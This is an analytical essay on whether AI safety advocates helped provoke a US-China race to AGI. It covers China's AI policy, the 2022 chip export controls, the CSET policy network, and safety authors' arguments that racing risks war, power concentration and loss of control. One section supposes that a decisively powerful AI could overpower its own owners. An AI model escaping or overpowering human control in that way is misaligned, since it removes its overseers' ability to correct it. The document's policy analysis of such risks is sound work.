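By this standard, China's published plans are mostly evidence of competition. The 2017 plan aimed at leadership in AI. The later "AI+" initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and its most urgent purpose is to support an economy with an ageing population. The government's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. People who see a technology this way want a lot of it, but they seldom expect the first country to build it to rule the others.

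China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, and the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" than to what Americans usually mean by AGI. A reader who expects a race could still take the sentence as the start of one.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, reviewed the evidence in The Wire China in September 2025. They found that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and doubted that current methods would be enough to reach it. The country's leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and they saw no sign of a major investment in anything like a Manhattan Project. Helen Toner of CSET formed a compatible impression when she visited China that year. She said in ChinaTalk's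 *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* that the Chinese organisers of one recent discussion could not agree whether to talk only about superintelligence or about wider questions of development.

China's AI companies have larger ambitions than its government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, but their companies spend much less than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the time of Transformer's article, including from its stock market listing, whereas Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Chinese developers compete instead on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products, partly because they lack chips and partly because Beijing wants them to. A shortage of chips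 is less reassuring than a lack of interest would be, because companies that lack the chips to race now may get them later.

DeepSeek's success in late 2024 and early 2025 provides something like a test of whether Beijing was racing to AGI. Clark, by then at Anthropic, said that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. A government that wanted to win such a race now had an obvious national champion to supply with chips. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, Beijing reacted to the success of Zhipu and DeepSeek by promoting wider adoption of AI. A 2026 Transformer article found no concerted move by the government to pool computing power, which a serious state-led effort would need.

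Other evidence suggests more state involvement. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Xi Jinping calling AI "a strategic technology" at a meeting of the party's leadership in April 2025, where he urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software and warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Amadori and colleagues cite the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of investment and a Reuters report that China had told its leading AI specialists to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Both would make sense if China expects a long technological conflict, but neither shows whether it is aiming for AGI. The money could pay for robots and chip factories, and a government might protect its engineers whatever they are building.

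By July 2026 the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) was describing new models from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Moonshot as highly capable. Both companies released these models openly, so others could download and adapt them. Open release is an odd way to pursue a decisive advantage, since it gives rivals much of the achievement. It makes more sense for companies that are behind and want customers and goodwill abroad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a paper from October, likewise finds that AI competition has not yet reached the levels of secrecy and technology control of the nuclear arms race.

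None of this rules out a secret programme like the original Manhattan Project. Chinese officials could also read the American commission's recommendation in November 2024, so anything they did afterwards may have been a response to it. Even if the 2026 Five-Year Plan is a step towards a race, it does not show that there was one when the commission voted. On the public evidence, China was competing hard in AI in 2024 and some of its companies hoped to build AGI, but the state was not racing to build it first.

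### How a mistaken belief can have other origins

Pressure to race is exogenous if safety advocates did not create it, whether or not the fear behind it was accurate. So even if China was not racing, it does not follow that someone from the safety movement persuaded Washington that it was. A hypothetical official in 2018 might read the real Chinese plan, hear a contractor say that China is outspending the United States, and be told by the head of an AI company that Beijing has an AGI project. He may well come to believe in a race that does not exist without ever having met a safety advocate.

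Karl Mueller, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about a rival's AI can matter as much as the rival's actual abilities. Even if a first strike were technically impossible, one side's fear that the other was about to become capable of it might provoke a war. A funding decision requires much less, because officials only have to believe that the danger is real enough to justify the money.

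People who sell a technology are well placed to create such beliefs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* attributes much of the lobbying about a race to the technology industry, and compares it to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. AI companies know far more than officials about what models can do, and they benefit from both federal contracts and light regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom the paper quotes, goes further, concluding that people associated with the United States constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. That claim is hard to reconcile with the stated aims of DeepSeek and Zhipu, unless it refers only to the Chinese state.

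The talk of a race may also have come after the decisions. One speaker at a Brookings event called it a "rationalization of policy" that Americans find convenient because their politics works well when there is a competitor. The speaker did not think it motivated most US policy, but granted that some people in both countries sincerely believe in it. If the speaker is right, officials wanted to support the AI industry for economic and political reasons and used China to justify it. Neither the safety movement nor the lobbyists would then have had as much influence as their critics suppose. Kuiken does not fit this description very well, because he argued to his colleagues about being surprised by China when he introduced the idea of the programme, and that appears to have been his reason for proposing it.

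A false belief about China might also have come from authors close to the safety movement. Aschenbrenner did not think China was racing yet, but he advised the United States to assume an all-out Chinese effort once Beijing understood what AGI meant. A hurried reader could easily have missed the distinction. If the commissioners were wrong about China, their error alone does not show whether Altman, Aschenbrenner, a contractor or nobody misled them.

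The belief could also become true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the American story becomes widely accepted. People who later see two national AGI programmes may conclude that the pressure existed from the beginning.

### Why AGI became the object

Most of the evidence so far is not about AGI, which weakens the case. Zuckerberg was defending facial recognition, Wang wanted the armed forces to adopt AI faster, and the Pentagon's budget paid for military applications. A country could compete in all of these areas for decades without deciding that one invention would settle the contest. Altman's pitch was about AGI, but officials do not seem to have believed him.

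A government that believes one invention could settle its contest with China has reason to spend heavily for even a small chance of preventing defeat. Suppose a crash programme costs $80 billion a year, as Levin and Maas calculated. If an official expects defeat in an ordinary industrial contest to cost the country $500 billion, one year of the programme is worth the money only if it has at least a 16 percent chance of preventing that defeat. If defeat instead means permanent subordination to China, as in Kuiken's "perpetual strategic disadvantage", and the official puts the loss at $10 trillion, a 0.8 percent chance is enough. The loss figures are invented, but they show why an official who believes in decisive advantage needs so little evidence about China.

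Safety researchers had done more than anyone to develop this idea. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), the technology analyst Paul Triolo, a critic of American policy, traces two parts of current thinking to people who worked on AI alignment: the proposal to control AI by restricting the chips it needs, and the concept of decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom had discussed without any particular country in mind. Triolo says that around 2021 and 2022 a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed to a concern about China. An article in Transformer reports something similar, although it mostly blames industry. After ChatGPT, Washington policy circles took up the ideas that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate, all of which safety writers had been arguing about for years.

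Triolo's history damages the safety movement more than the history of lobbying helps it, because it explains what lobbying doesn't. But he mainly explains export controls, which are meant to slow China down. Someone can accept that account and still doubt that it applies to a crash programme, which the commission proposed separately and for which Kuiken gave his own reasons.

Defenders of the safety movement answer that AI companies and their products had made AGI a familiar goal by 2024. OpenAI and its competitors said openly that they were trying to build it, and raised enormous sums to do so. Anyone who had used ChatGPT and its successors could see how fast they were improving and wonder where it would end, without reading an essay about it. Kuiken's remark to Axios that everyone seemed to be headed towards AGI fits this account. The companies' leaders also supplied the idea of a permanent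 lead. Werner found that the early writings of Amodei and Altman showed a deep conviction that AI was a winner-take-all game and that the great danger was an adversary winning it.

This answer explains the timing better than the safety movement's writings do. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Washington did not propose a crash programme for ten years. Officials apparently dismissed Altman's claim in 2017, when the best language models could barely write a coherent paragraph. The proposal came two years after ChatGPT. If ideas alone had been enough, it could have come much sooner. But people sometimes need both an idea and a reason to take it seriously, and the models may have given them a reason to believe what safety writers had already worked out.

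The companies' independence from the safety movement is also debatable. Amodei is a chief executive and one of the most prominent people to come out of the movement. In 2017, according to Triolo, he warned that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". Seven years later he proposed that democracies seek military superiority through AI. Counting the first statement as safety advocacy and the second as industry lobbying would be arbitrary. Altman is easier to classify as an executive, but Landau-Taylor would say that OpenAI existed partly because of the movement's warnings.

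China offers a rough comparison. It is part of the same rivalry, and it has several companies that want to build AGI and researchers who can see what the latest models do. Some of its scientists also have their own ideas about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs an institute in Beijing devoted to general AI, doubts that making language models larger will be enough and thinks an AGI must be able to act in the physical world. The ambition to build AGI evidently does not require an American safety movement. But few people in China seem to believe that the first to succeed will dominate everyone else. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher who studies technology and geopolitics, says he does not see the "epic, messianic narrative" of the American debate in most Chinese discussion.

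China also has rivalry, ambitious companies and visible progress, but it has apparently not started a government race to AGI. This suggests that the American proposal needed something more, and the belief in decisive advantage is a good candidate. But the comparison is far from exact, because China has fewer advanced chips, less private capital and a different political system, and a country that is behind may see little point in announcing a race. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks it would make no sense for Chinese laboratories in their position to bet everything on computing power. Their restraint could reflect limited resources. If so, China would start to look more like the United States as its supply of chips grew, whether or not Bostrom's arguments had any influence there.

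## Export controls and the policy network funded by safety donors

China's shortage of chips is partly the result of American policy. On 7 October 2022, two years before the commission proposed its crash programme, the Biden administration cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Several officials who designed the policy came from CSET, a think tank that owed its existence to a safety donor. The controls are therefore the most concrete test of the charge against the safety movement. Critics can only infer that *Situational Awareness* reached the commission, but public records show that people with links to the movement held office in 2021 and 2022, and that the government adopted a policy close to what they had recommended.

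### What the controls did

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to send China certain high-performance chips or computers that contained them. The bureau would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", so exporters could expect a refusal. The rule also covered some chipmaking equipment and goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, and it required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make the most advanced chips.

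Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule that applied only to exports from the United States would not have covered them. The bureau therefore extended the foreign direct product rule, which gives the United States jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American technology. The extended rule stopped sales to China of Nvidia's two best AI chips, the A100 and H100.

The bureau justified the controls by saying that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous weapons systems, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. It also cited China's ambition to lead the world in AI, but did not mention AGI or the danger of losing control of AI in its explanation.

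*Walling Off China* (2025), The Wire China's account based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, also describes ordinary security concerns. President Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. That August, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded by sending warships and firing missiles into the waters around the island. A former official said the episode "clarified" the need to act quickly but was not the reason for the controls.

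### Why chips

People who study how governments might regulate AI had a more general reason to be interested in chips. Developers need data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute is the easiest of these for a government to control. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but a chip is a physical object that a supplier can refuse to sell. Training a leading model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre, which is hard to hide. Officials can count the chips and measure their performance. A few companies dominate chip design and manufacture, so a government has few suppliers to supervise.

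A calculation with invented round numbers shows how limiting chips limits models. Suppose that training a leading model takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations and that a good chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Training then takes 5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 580,000 chip-days. A company with 5,800 chips can finish in 100 days, but one with 580 chips needs nearly three years, by which time its competitors will have better models. Better algorithms weaken the limit. If they cut the computing required to a third each year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, a company with 580 chips that starts two years later can finish in about 110 days. Limiting a country's chips therefore delays when it can train a model of a given quality, but keeps it behind only while others continue to add computing power.

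This argument applies to any developer in any country. Sastry and colleagues discuss using compute to help regulators see what developers are building, to enforce rules against reckless projects, and to change the overall pace of AI progress. Their list of possible measures includes a "joint AI megaproject". They disagree among themselves about which measures would be desirable, and they warn that careless controls could concentrate power and encourage evasion. Their paper came out 16 months after the controls, so it could not have inspired them, but other researchers had made much of the argument earlier.

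### How China became the target

Some of those researchers had been writing about a contest between democracies and their rivals since at least January 2019, when CSET (2019) warned the Commerce Department of substantial risks to national and global security if democracies lost their lead in AI. Carrick Flynn (2020) repeated the warning in almost the same words in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*. He had helped run the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which was known for studying existential risk.

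Two months later, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn 2020) applied the point about concentrated suppliers to China in detail. A leading chip factory cost more than $10 billion, and manufacturing equipment could account for 80 percent of that. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan had over 90 percent of the equipment market, and China had about 2 percent. If the three countries stopped selling, China would find it nearly impossible to build or maintain advanced factories and would have to import its best chips. Khan and Flynn estimated that China's share of world chipmaking capacity, adjusted for quality, would fall from 3 percent to 0.2 percent. Democracies could then decide which Chinese customers got chips, and refuse to supply the army and the surveillance agencies.

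Khan and Flynn still wanted to sell China chips for peaceful commercial use, because a complete ban would give Chinese factories a protected market. The 2022 rule went further by keeping the most advanced chips from commercial buyers too. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* recommended that the United States and its allies "undercut" China's efforts to make its own advanced chips. It gave a safety reason as well as a strategic one, arguing that democracies that controlled chip production could make sure AI was developed "safely and ethically".

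Law and geography also help explain why a general idea about governing AI became a policy against China. American companies train most of the leading models, so a limit meant to slow AI everywhere would have mainly restricted them, and the government had no law that let it impose such a limit. It could already block exports, and the essential suppliers were in the United States or allied countries.

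The first Trump administration had also tried the method. In 2019 it tried to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from American technology, but this had little effect because suppliers said goods shipped from other countries were not American exports. In 2020 it closed that gap with the foreign direct product rule. It also restricted sales to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to block exports of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Chris McGuire, who led research at the 2021 national security commission on AI, told The Wire China that his colleagues had noticed a chokepoint in the supply chain, and that the Trump administration had shown the government had the tools to exploit it.

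### The money and the people

The safety movement's clearest contribution is funding. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $55 million over five years to launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in January 2019. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the funder added $8 million and $38.9 million in 2021, bringing the total to just over $100 million.

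In explaining the grant, Open Philanthropy complained that national security officials often focused too much on technological superiority. It feared that a single-minded pursuit of superiority would make accidents and arms races more likely, and hoped that better advice would make officials more careful. It also listed ways the grant might go wrong, including that CSET might bring about premature regulation by drawing official attention to AI. It did not list the possibility that CSET's own researchers would help the government pursue superiority over China.

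Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and the 2021 commission were the two most influential institutions outside government in working out the policy. By 2021 several people from both had joined the Biden administration.

| Person | Role before or during the controls | Known earlier link to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Led CSET and sat on the 2021 commission, then joined the White House science office | Researched existential risk at Oxford |
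| Saif Khan | Wrote on chips at CSET, then helped to design the controls in government | Co-wrote a report for Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Ben Buchanan | Fellow at CSET, then a White House technology adviser | None known; wrote a book on cybersecurity |
| Tarun Chhabra | Wrote on chip controls at CSET, then became a key architect of the policy in the White House | None known |
| Chris McGuire | Led research at the 2021 commission, then joined the administration | None known |
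| Jake Sullivan | National security adviser, whose backing the plan needed | None known |

*AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), which Khan co-wrote, shows how small this policy network was. It reviews the tools the US government could use to shape AI, and thanks Matheny, Flynn, Helen Toner and Luke Muehlhauser for comments or discussion. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, where Muehlhauser had handled the grant to CSET. But people who comment on one another's drafts do not necessarily agree about China.

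These officials' motives are harder to establish than their jobs. Matheny had long worried about existential risk, but he had also led the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, and either experience could explain his support for the controls. Chhabra, who did much to win the cooperation of several departments, has no known background in AI safety beyond his work at CSET. CSET's funding from safety donors is not enough to classify him as a safety advocate, because the same test would include the former CIA analysts who worked there.

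Accounts of this network usually also mention RAND and the Horizon Fellowship. Matheny became head of RAND after leaving the White House, and Transformer includes RAND among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about AI. Open Philanthropy funded RAND, although one gift that the donor lists, $2.5 million in 2025, came too late to affect either the controls or the commission. Open Philanthropy also supported the Horizon Fellowship, which placed fellows working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during Biden's presidency. The fellowship gave people from the donor's network access to government, but that does not establish what they argued for there, and Transformer does not connect any fellow with the export controls or the commission's proposal.

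### The case against the controls

Jacob Davis, who writes for the socialist magazine Jacobin, blamed the controls on longtermists, people who consider improving the far future a moral priority and often work on existential risk. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) called them "key players" in Biden's decision. Davis went further in February 2024, writing in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* that the controls gave "every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET. His evidence included public testimony in which Matheny, in September 2020, and Khan, in March 2021, asked Congress for controls on chipmaking equipment.

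Davis was right that people from CSET had argued for such a policy before they took office. That is far better evidence of influence than anyone has produced for *Situational Awareness* and the commission, but it does not show that CSET directed the controls. According to The Wire China, the officials were told to begin work on chipmaking equipment as early as the presidential transition, and they needed Sullivan's backing, the president's approval and the help of several departments. Biden wanted the controls to be "surgical", but he told his team to "go for the jugular" in competing with China more broadly, so the former think tank employees could give him a plan without having to persuade him to be hostile.

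Some of Davis's other examples are weaker. He lists Kevin Wolf of CSET among the leading advocates of the controls, but Wolf had run export policy at the Commerce Department for years before he joined CSET in February 2022, around the time Biden approved the plan. Davis also thought the rule's warning about nuclear and hypersonic weapons could have come from a CSET paper. Khan and Flynn had mentioned both, but a defence official would worry about nuclear weapons without CSET's advice.

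Davis also blamed Eric Schmidt, the chairman of the 2021 commission. Members of the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about whether Schmidt was a longtermist. One thought he saw AI much as an earlier generation had seen the atomic bomb, as something dangerous that America should build first. Another replied that many organisations with longtermist origins had joined the race to build AI, so the movement could not disown everyone whose actions turned out badly. A third thought the case for including Matheny was much stronger.

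A later Jacobin article, *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026), instead attributes talk of an existential contest with China to Silicon Valley's wish to escape regulation. That may explain why companies oppose safety laws, but it does not explain the chip controls, because the companies that stood to lose sales fought them. Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips for China, which the US government banned in 2023, and a former senior Commerce official recalled that the company "wanted no line to be drawn". Industry pressure mostly worked against race policy on this issue, so the role of the people from CSET is harder to dismiss.

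A more general objection is that the controls were based on the premise of a race and helped to start one. The United States had little reason to keep AI chips from China's commercial buyers unless it meant to stay ahead of China as a whole, and Chinese officials could see this. Three weeks before the announcement, Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as chips was no longer enough, and that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* called the policy "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". China later restricted American access to critical minerals. Negotiating limits on AI with Beijing became harder after October 2022.

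### What supporters of the controls wanted

After the commission reported, members of the Effective Altruism Forum argued about which side their own policy experts had taken. Oliver Habryka had heard that many policy people close to Open Philanthropy had been hawkish for years, and that several leaders "basically agreed with the China part" of Aschenbrenner's essay. He warned that these were rumours, about 50 percent likely to be true. He was about 80 percent confident that Dario Amodei had long used the need to beat China to justify Anthropic's research on more capable models. Habryka guessed that a large share of the movement's policy specialists would have supported something like the commission's proposal, or at least not opposed it much.

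Another member remembered nearly the opposite. He said that under Matheny, CSET had a reputation for trying to calm relations with China and had done early research to refute exaggerated claims about Chinese AI. Effective altruists took part, he said, because the claims were false and because they thought such fears made an arms race more likely. Published work supports at least some of this, including Toner's article on the weaknesses of Chinese AI, which the commission cited. A third member of the forum was grateful for her efforts to dispel hawkishness.

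Habryka did not think this settled the matter. He saw the export controls as a central example of hawkishness and a plausible precursor to the commission's proposal. He wanted to know whether people had favoured quickly establishing overwhelming dominance over China or trying to negotiate without setting an example by racing. The other member conceded that some supporters of the controls had wanted dominance, but not by investing heavily in American AI. Those supporters liked the controls partly because the restrictions set China back without bringing the United States much closer to AGI.

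Both recollections may be accurate, because someone can correct false claims about China's progress and still want to prevent that progress. Opinions also differed within the movement and may have changed. One participant thought that "we need to beat China" had been the mainstream position just before ChatGPT, while another thought people had mostly adopted it after working in Washington, where it is damaging to say both that AI will be very powerful and that America need not hurry. Participants disagreed about what to fear, too. If an AI under Chinese control would be nearly as bad as one under nobody's control, even a small chance of a Chinese victory might justify a race. One commenter rejected the comparison, arguing that China's values presumably include people staying alive and mostly having good experiences.

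A later defence of the movement partly supports Habryka's picture of it. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, claims that safety advocates "actually want to win the race with China", because people who take superintelligence seriously do not want dictators to have it. It mainly argues that export controls affect America's lead far more than safety laws do. It estimates that the proposed safety laws would raise model training costs by 1 or 2 percent, which would reduce a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. It also cites a projection that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued. Large legal sales of advanced chips could reduce the advantage to about twofold.

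These figures help explain how someone worried about safety could support the controls. If computing power grows *g*-fold each year, an *R*-fold advantage is a lead of log *R* / log *g* years. With threefold annual growth, a 31-fold advantage is worth about three years and a twofold advantage less than eight months. A government with a three-year lead could pause for the six months that Aschenbrenner thought safety might require and still be well ahead, but one with an eight-month lead would lose most of its advantage.

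This argument assumes the government is willing to give up some of its lead, but Sullivan's doctrine was to seek "as large of a lead as possible", which leaves no surplus to give up, however far ahead the country is. The controls might still reduce the pressure for a crash programme by making a Chinese victory look less likely. Safety advocates could hope for this effect, but the government did not give it as a reason for the controls.

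The government's reasons for export controls were also much older than the safety movement. During the Cold War, Western countries limited the Soviet Union's access to technology through a committee called CoCom. Dean Ball, who had by then helped write the second Trump administration's AI plan, doubted even the military explanation. He told The Wire China that the Chinese army would use AI whatever chips the United States sold, and that the real purpose was economic competition. If he is right, officials had a strong reason to restrict chips without any theory of AGI. Transformer, however, attributes Biden's policy partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Some officials may well have believed this privately but cited surveillance and missiles because those arguments are easier to defend in a regulation.

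### One policy or two

Denying China chips and funding an American crash programme are different policies. The Commerce Department could restrict exports under existing law, and its export office has a budget of about $50 million a year for policing chips, according to the essay on Astral Codex Ten. A programme on the scale Levin and Maas described would cost more than a thousand times as much and need congressional approval. Amodei wanted the controls without a state programme. Gina Raimondo, who ran the Commerce Department under Biden, called holding China back "a fool's errand", and someone who agreed with her might prefer to spend more at home.

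The policies do share the premise that the United States must stay ahead. CSET had recommended measures to "promote" the supply of advanced chips as well as to "protect" it, so denial was only half of its strategy. But controls make sense even if AGI is decades away, because advanced chips already have military uses. A race to AGI makes sense only with three further premises, none of which the export controls supplied: that AGI is fairly close, that the first country to build it gains a great deal, and that private companies would otherwise build it too slowly.

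Export controls could still have helped lead to Manhattan Project proposals. They made a large lead over China in AI an official goal and led officials to think of computing power as a strategic resource. They also gave Beijing a reason to expect hostility, which matters if the United States and China are in a trust dilemma. Controls also tend to disappoint the officials who impose them. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison with CoCom, finds that such systems grow over time, which weakens their enforcement, and that the Soviet Union obtained important technologies despite CoCom. An official who sees restrictions repeatedly evaded may decide that the only reliable way to stay ahead is to move faster.

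For two years, however, the government usually responded to leaks in the controls by adding more controls. It banned exports of Nvidia's weaker chips in 2023 and restricted memory chips in December 2024. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a framework for AI chip sales worldwide. Washington began to loosen its restrictions only after 2024. The commission's report fits this pattern because it recommended tighter export controls separately from the AGI programme and did not present the programme as a remedy for the controls' failure.

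The controls probably made the commission's proposal somewhat more likely, mainly by making a lead in AI a goal that both parties accepted. People from a network funded by safety donors helped design the controls, so they share responsibility for that effect. Their share is limited, because the Trump administration had already begun to restrict chips and Biden's senior officials wanted to compete with China anyway. Michael Kuiken also knew that chips were a national security matter before the controls took effect, because he had worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, which became law two months earlier.

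## Security arguments that safety authors made against a government race

CSET's researchers had used security arguments to help the United States pull ahead of China. Others in AI safety used them to oppose an American race to superintelligence, and several were responding directly to the commission. If their reasoning is right, presenting AI as a threat to the nation does not by itself lead to a crash programme, and officials' use of the idea deserves more of the blame. Most of them published after November 2024, however, so their work does not show what safety advocates were telling Washington before the commission made its proposal.

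### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark posted *The Hopium Wars* on LessWrong on 13 October 2024, only five weeks before the commission published its report and two days after its cut-off for new information. He argued that Dario Amodei's entente strategy would harm American security, whatever one thought of its ethics. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, he wrote, but in a "suicide race" both sides lose as soon as either one finishes, because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He expected that an American push for AGI would lead China to speed up too, and that both countries would neglect safety as a result.

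Tegmark also wrote that the entente strategy was gaining support among technologists and people in national security and AI safety, and that some privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China". He opposed the strategy and named few of its supporters, but he wrote this before there was a Manhattan Project proposal to blame anyone for, and Oliver Habryka later had much the same impression of the AI safety movement's policy specialists.

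Tegmark's alternative was "tool AI", controllable AI that helps people with specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for it, as it does for drugs and aircraft. A company could release AGI only after showing quantitatively that it could control the system. His benchmark was the nuclear industry, where the risk of a meltdown has to be below 0.0001 percent a year. He thought governments would adopt such rules out of self-interest, so Washington and Beijing would not have to trust each other first. But a government loses little by regulating drugs strictly, whereas one that believes AGI would give it a decisive advantage would expect a rule against AGI to stop it from winning the race.

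On 20 November, the day after the commission reported, Tegmark responded for the Future of Life Institute. He called the proposed project a threat to national security because, he argued, AGI could improve itself faster than anyone could manage. He accused the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable. The commission did not address control in its recommendation, so the accusation goes beyond the text. He also inferred from the report's technical confusions that the commission had consulted few AI experts. If he was right, safety researchers had little chance to give the commission their forecasts or warnings directly.

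Officials could have read other security arguments for caution before the vote. In 2018 Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, warned in a report for the Center for a New American Security that militaries could lose control of the technologies they were competing to build. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison called for AI arms control in Foreign Affairs in October 2023, and a year later Yoshua Bengio wrote about AGI and international security for the Aspen Strategy Group. Of the four, only Bengio was a prominent safety advocate. The commission's recommendation does not reflect their concerns.

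### How a race could defeat itself

Tegmark's case depends on his pessimism about controlling AI. One reader of *The Hopium Wars* thought the real disagreement was over whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman tried to avoid that dispute in *The Manhattan Trap*, which they dated December 2024 and circulated in January 2025. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is. They grant race supporters' premises that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They derive three dangers from these premises.

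One argument was that a race could lead to war between great powers. Nuclear states deter one another because each could retaliate after an attack. If superintelligence would let the United States disable China's nuclear weapons, China would have to stop the American project before it succeeded, because afterwards China could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. It might use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even a small nuclear strike against data centres and chip factories, and hope that Washington would not respond with all-out war.

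Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to escape this risk. China might fail to grasp the importance of superintelligence, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The United States might hide the project, but its energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. Or China might expect to win and therefore not attack, but that would require a race so close that neither side could slow down for safety without falling behind.

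Katzke and Futerman argue that better protection against spies would not remove the security risks of a race. Aschenbrenner had wanted isolated, heavily guarded data centres. If Chinese spies got in anyway, the American lead would disappear. If they were kept out, China would have more reason to attack, and it would have fewer targets to hit because the work would be concentrated in a few sites. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which countries that were falling behind regularly turned to military conflict, although players risk much less than governments do.

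The winner could also lose control of what it has built. This loss would be worse if the system gave a decisive advantage, since a system that could overpower every other military could also overpower its owner. It would also be more likely, because the system would have to surpass every rival's AI as well as every rival's army. That implies very rapid progress, which would leave researchers little time to develop new methods of control. A race would also give governments a reason to move people and computers from safety research to building more capable systems.

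The remaining danger is concentration of power. A system that would let the United States dominate China would also let the few people in charge of it take control at home, so Americans could lose their democracy even if they beat an authoritarian state to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner feared that a company's chief executive might use superintelligence to stage a coup, and he trusted the constitution to restrain a government project. Katzke and Futerman doubt that courts or Congress could restrain anyone with that much power, especially if the project had begun in haste and secrecy.

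This critique is strongest against someone like Aschenbrenner, who accepts both premises. It is weaker against Jacob Helberg, whose case for technological dominance rested on population and GDP, or against an official who expects AGI to strengthen the economy gradually. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, where Katzke also worked, asked in May 2025 what would happen if the United States won the race but did not gain a decisive advantage. He pointed out that in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still could not impose its will. A race might leave both countries better armed without making either dominant, as in the Cold War.

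That July, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argued in *Against racing to AGI* that a state might need AI many steps ahead of its rival's to dominate that rival, and that such a lead would be hard to keep. They put AI companies' cybersecurity at level 2 or 3 on a scale where only level 5 can stop the best-resourced foreign spies, so a rival could catch up by stealing the leading model. If they and Mateusz are right, racing for a decisive weapon invites attack, and the permanent lead that seemed to justify the race can't be won with anything less.

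### When restraint pays

Katzke and Futerman argue that their three dangers make the situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Supporters of a race often reply that it may be terrible but is unavoidable, which would be true in a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the state receiving them.

| Outcome for a state | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
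|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 4 | 3 |
| It races alone | 3 | 4 |
| Both states race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, on average. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better only if *p* is more than one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 1 + 2*p* and racing is worth 2 + 2*p*, so racing is better by one point whatever the value of *p*.

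The two games differ only in whether a state would rather have superintelligence to itself or have nobody build it. In the trust dilemma, talk about a rival can be enough to start a race. An American official who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that China will hold back values restraint at 2.8 and racing at 2.6. If testimony and headlines lower his estimate to 40 percent, he values restraint at 2.2 and racing at 2.4, so he now prefers to race, although nothing in China has changed. Chinese officials who see the new American programme then have good reason to lower their own estimate of American restraint. Helberg's claim that China was racing towards AGI would make anyone who believed it expect less restraint from China, and so would Michael Kuiken's advice to assume that China might be much further ahead than it seemed.

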